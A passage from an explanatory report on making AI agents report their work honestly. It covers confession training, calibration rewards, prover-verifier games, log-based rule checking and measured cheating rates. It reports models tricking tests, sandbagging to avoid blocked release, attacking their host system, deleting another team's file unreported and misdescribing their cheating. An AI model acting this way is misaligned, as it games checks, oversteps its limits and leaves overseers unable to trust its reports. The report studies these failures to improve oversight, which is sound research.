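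If the penalty is used alone, an agent could avoid it by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Developers can prevent this by adding one point for a right answer. The expected reward is then p² − (x − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and x is the stated confidence, so the agent gains both from being right more often and from stating its real estimate. Damani and colleagues trained models on this combined reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) and reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

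The method needs training questions with known answers, which are expensive in law and medicine. It also rewards the agent for reporting its own estimate, even though that estimate can be badly wrong. If the Brooklyn agent is wrongly 95% sure that First Department decisions govern, its expected score is highest when it reports 95%. Training can correct this overconfidence only if it includes enough questions on which the agent is similarly sure and wrong.

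### Confessions

A probability gives no hint of what might be wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own shortcuts and broken instructions. The researchers used a version of GPT-5 Thinking, and the training goes as follows:

1. The model completes a task, and the usual scorer rewards the answer.
2. A further instruction asks for a "confession". The model lists everything the answer should have satisfied, states whether it did so, with its reasons, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
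3. A separate judge scores only the confession, for completeness and accuracy.
4. The confession's score never changes the answer's score.

The last step removes the penalty for admitting a fault. If an admission reduced the reward for the answer, the model would learn to hide its shortcuts. With separate scores, the model can keep the reward it gained from a shortcut and earn more by reporting it.

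The judge can be fooled too, so this works only if honesty is the easier way to satisfy it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is, using the example of a programming problem so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of tricking the tests. Tricking the tests earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half of the time. But the model can easily demonstrate the trick it used, and honesty earns more reward on average if the judge accepts that admission more than half of the time.

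In one experiment that supports the argument, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to put the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the true length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The model's confessions became more accurate, even though the judge that scored them was also bad at counting, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

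Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. A reader would rather know what share of violations go unreported. The share unreported would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth.

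Barak and colleagues later compared the model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. After the training, when the model had misbehaved, it was more likely to admit that it had failed a requirement as a result. One exception was a test that tempted the model to do badly on purpose by telling it that a high score would prevent its release. Most of the missed cases in that test were borderline, because the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

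Confessions mostly fail when the model is confused and doesn't realise it has made a mistake, as the Brooklyn agent was. In a confession, that agent would probably list "find the governing appellate decisions" as a requirement and mark it as met. The list could still help if it included a more specific requirement, such as "the decisions must bind the court where the client will sue". The lawyer could then see that the agent had considered the point and dispute its conclusion. Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer people's questions honestly but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

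*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, also objects that an admission is easy to check because it names a fault, while a statement that everything is fine is as hard to check as the work itself. As models get better at predicting which false reassurances a judge will accept, honesty may stop being the easier option. The reply accepts that OpenAI's argument probably holds for current models, so the objection is a prediction about later ones. But it applies to reports that find no problems in general, which professionals will see far more often than admissions.

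### Reasoning for a weaker checker

Some answers can carry their own proof, or at least steps that a reader can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write such steps for school mathematics problems. They repeated three stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a written solution is correct.
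2. A larger model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The larger model also learns, in a separate "sneaky" role, to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and these become training material for the next verifier.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. People with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, although they had taken no part in the training. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder for people to check, but it improved the model's accuracy more than training with the verifier did.

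People became worse at checking the sneaky solutions. The method therefore produces a model that is good at deceiving readers, and its developer has to keep the sneaky role out of the product. The method also requires problems with known answers. Unlike a school mathematics solution, a legal argument doesn't contain everything needed to check it. A small verifier that saw only the three First Department decisions would accept the argument because its reasoning is clear.

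Confessions rely on the same idea, that a weak judge can confirm a well-chosen piece of evidence more easily than it can assess the whole answer. A developer can even replace the judge with fixed rules when checking claims about what the agent did.

### Checking against the log

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, developed a language for such rules. It is based on temporal logic, which describes the order of events. In their notation, G means "always" and F means "eventually", so

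G(search → F cite)

means that the agent must follow every search with a citation at some later point. A law firm could write a similar rule for the Brooklyn agent:

G(search of one department → F search of all departments)

The software tests each rule against the recorded calls, without asking a model for its opinion. Every rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

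If this rule had a weight of 3 and the firm's other rules had a total weight of 5, an agent that broke only this rule would score 0.625.

Software can use the same rules to score a finished run, block a call while the agent is working, or reward the agent in training. If a rule requires a wider search after a filtered one, the software can't block the filtered search for breaking it, because the agent could still run the wider search later. The firm could instead block the final answer until the agent has run the wider search.

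Elkoussy and Perez tested blocking on seven models. When the software stopped a call that broke the rules and gave a warning, but let the model go ahead if it insisted, compliance rose in five models. Under a stricter version that ended the run after repeated violations, three models complied less than they had with no enforcement.

They also trained a small model with four billion parameters. On procedures unlike those in its training, its compliance score rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its share of right answers from 8% to 46%. On the full benchmark, right answers rose from 13% to 57%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 50 to nine. These gains can't all be attributed to the rules, because compliance made up only half of the reward. A quarter was for the right answer and another quarter for similarity to a correct run. The tools also did only simple arithmetic, and real searches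 are much messier.

Following a procedure is different from reporting on it honestly, but one of the rules applies to the answer itself and requires every name, file path and number in it to appear in some tool result. This generalizes the search that would have exposed the invented web domain in the security centre. Elkoussy and Perez tried the rule on 160 questions about where to find functions and classes in public software projects. Under the ordinary instructions, the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered about half of them correctly, but none of those correct answers satisfied the rule, apparently because the model often relied on its memory of the projects. A developer who saw only the answers couldn't tell that the log didn't support them.

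If the rule were used as a reward, an agent could pass by refusing to answer, because an answer that names nothing can't break the rule. When Elkoussy and Perez told the models to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, the larger models passed more often, mainly because they refused more often. A vague report would also pass more easily, since a claim such as "New York appellate courts apply a six-year period" contains little that software could look up. The rule can also pass unsupported claims, because a name can appear in a tool result that doesn't support the claim. It passed 20.9% of the answers, while a language model that read the whole log judged only 6.4% to be fully supported.

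A developer could extend such rules to other claims in the agent's report. "All tests pass" would require a test run with no failures after the last code change. "No irreversible actions" would require a log with no deletions, payments or sent messages. Someone who knows the work has to write each rule, and a mistake in a rule would train the agent to make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that tests the complete chain from an agent's actions to the evidence for its conclusions, so developers lack a standard way to compare results.

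### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, reorganised the company's guidance for model behaviour around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". This covers an agent's account of its own actions. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, including honesty about what they did and didn't do, how confident they are and any mistakes they made.

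A model may fall short of the aims these documents state. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays a Reuters report in which OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its guidelines. The company is exploring training methods to help them do so.

Developers also publish some measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For GPT-5's card, published in August 2025, OpenAI used a monitor to read reasoning traces and look for replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. It flagged 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies, compared with 4.8% of o3's. This measure is directly relevant to whether an agent reports its work accurately, but the figures are too old to describe current products. This kind of monitor also works only if the reasoning trace reveals the problem.

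### Why reports need outside checks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) found that neither reasoning traces nor self-reports were reliable enough. It examined models that had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Cheating meant going outside the task or breaking its explicit rules, for example by searching the internet for the solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the cheating rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

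When AISI asked whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often mentioned the action but presented it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. AISI did not train the models to confess, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's. But it shows that a developer can't get a reliable report just by adding a question at the end of the task.

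Some models also attacked the computer they were running on, or probed the evaluation software for the solution. An agent that can do this might be able to alter its own log. The logging software should therefore run where the agent can't reach it.

Newer models vary enormously in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks when working as agents. The AI security company Gray Swan measures this across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on December 1, 2026. The tracker gives the rates for OpenAI's and Google's latest models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the others.

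| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide, so small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, which a routine legal search may not.

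In one of them, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The Brooklyn report has a row for irreversible actions to cover cases like this, but the software should fill it in from the log, because the agent's own entry would be of little use.

The tracker measures how often agents cheat, but not how often they admit it. If GPT-6.2 Astra reported half of its cheating, it would leave about four unreported cases in 1,000 runs of this kind. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to report more than 99% of its cheating to leave as few. A firm can't tell from the reports how much of its cheating an agent admits, because an agent that hides a shortcut would hand in the same clean report as one that took none. The firm needs the log, an independent test, or a sample of tasks that a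 person has checked from the beginning.

### Trained reports and professional readers

None of these experiments tested a trained model's reports on clinicians, lawyers or analysts. Wen and colleagues studied freelancers and students, and the readers in the prover–verifier experiment checked school mathematics. Language models judged the confessions, and fixed rules scored the runs in *AgentLTL*. The experiments therefore don't show whether a busy doctor would read even an accurate confession, or whether a list of satisfied requirements would reassure her as the green ticks seem to have reassured users of the browser agent.

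Researchers could find out by extending the experiment proposed earlier, in which practising lawyers review memos with planted errors. Half of the lawyers would get an ordinary summary with each memo, and the other half a report from an agent trained to write one. Both groups would see the same memos and have access to the log.

The errors should include both deliberate shortcuts, such as skipping a citator search, and honest confusion like the Brooklyn agent's, which confession training seems less likely to expose.
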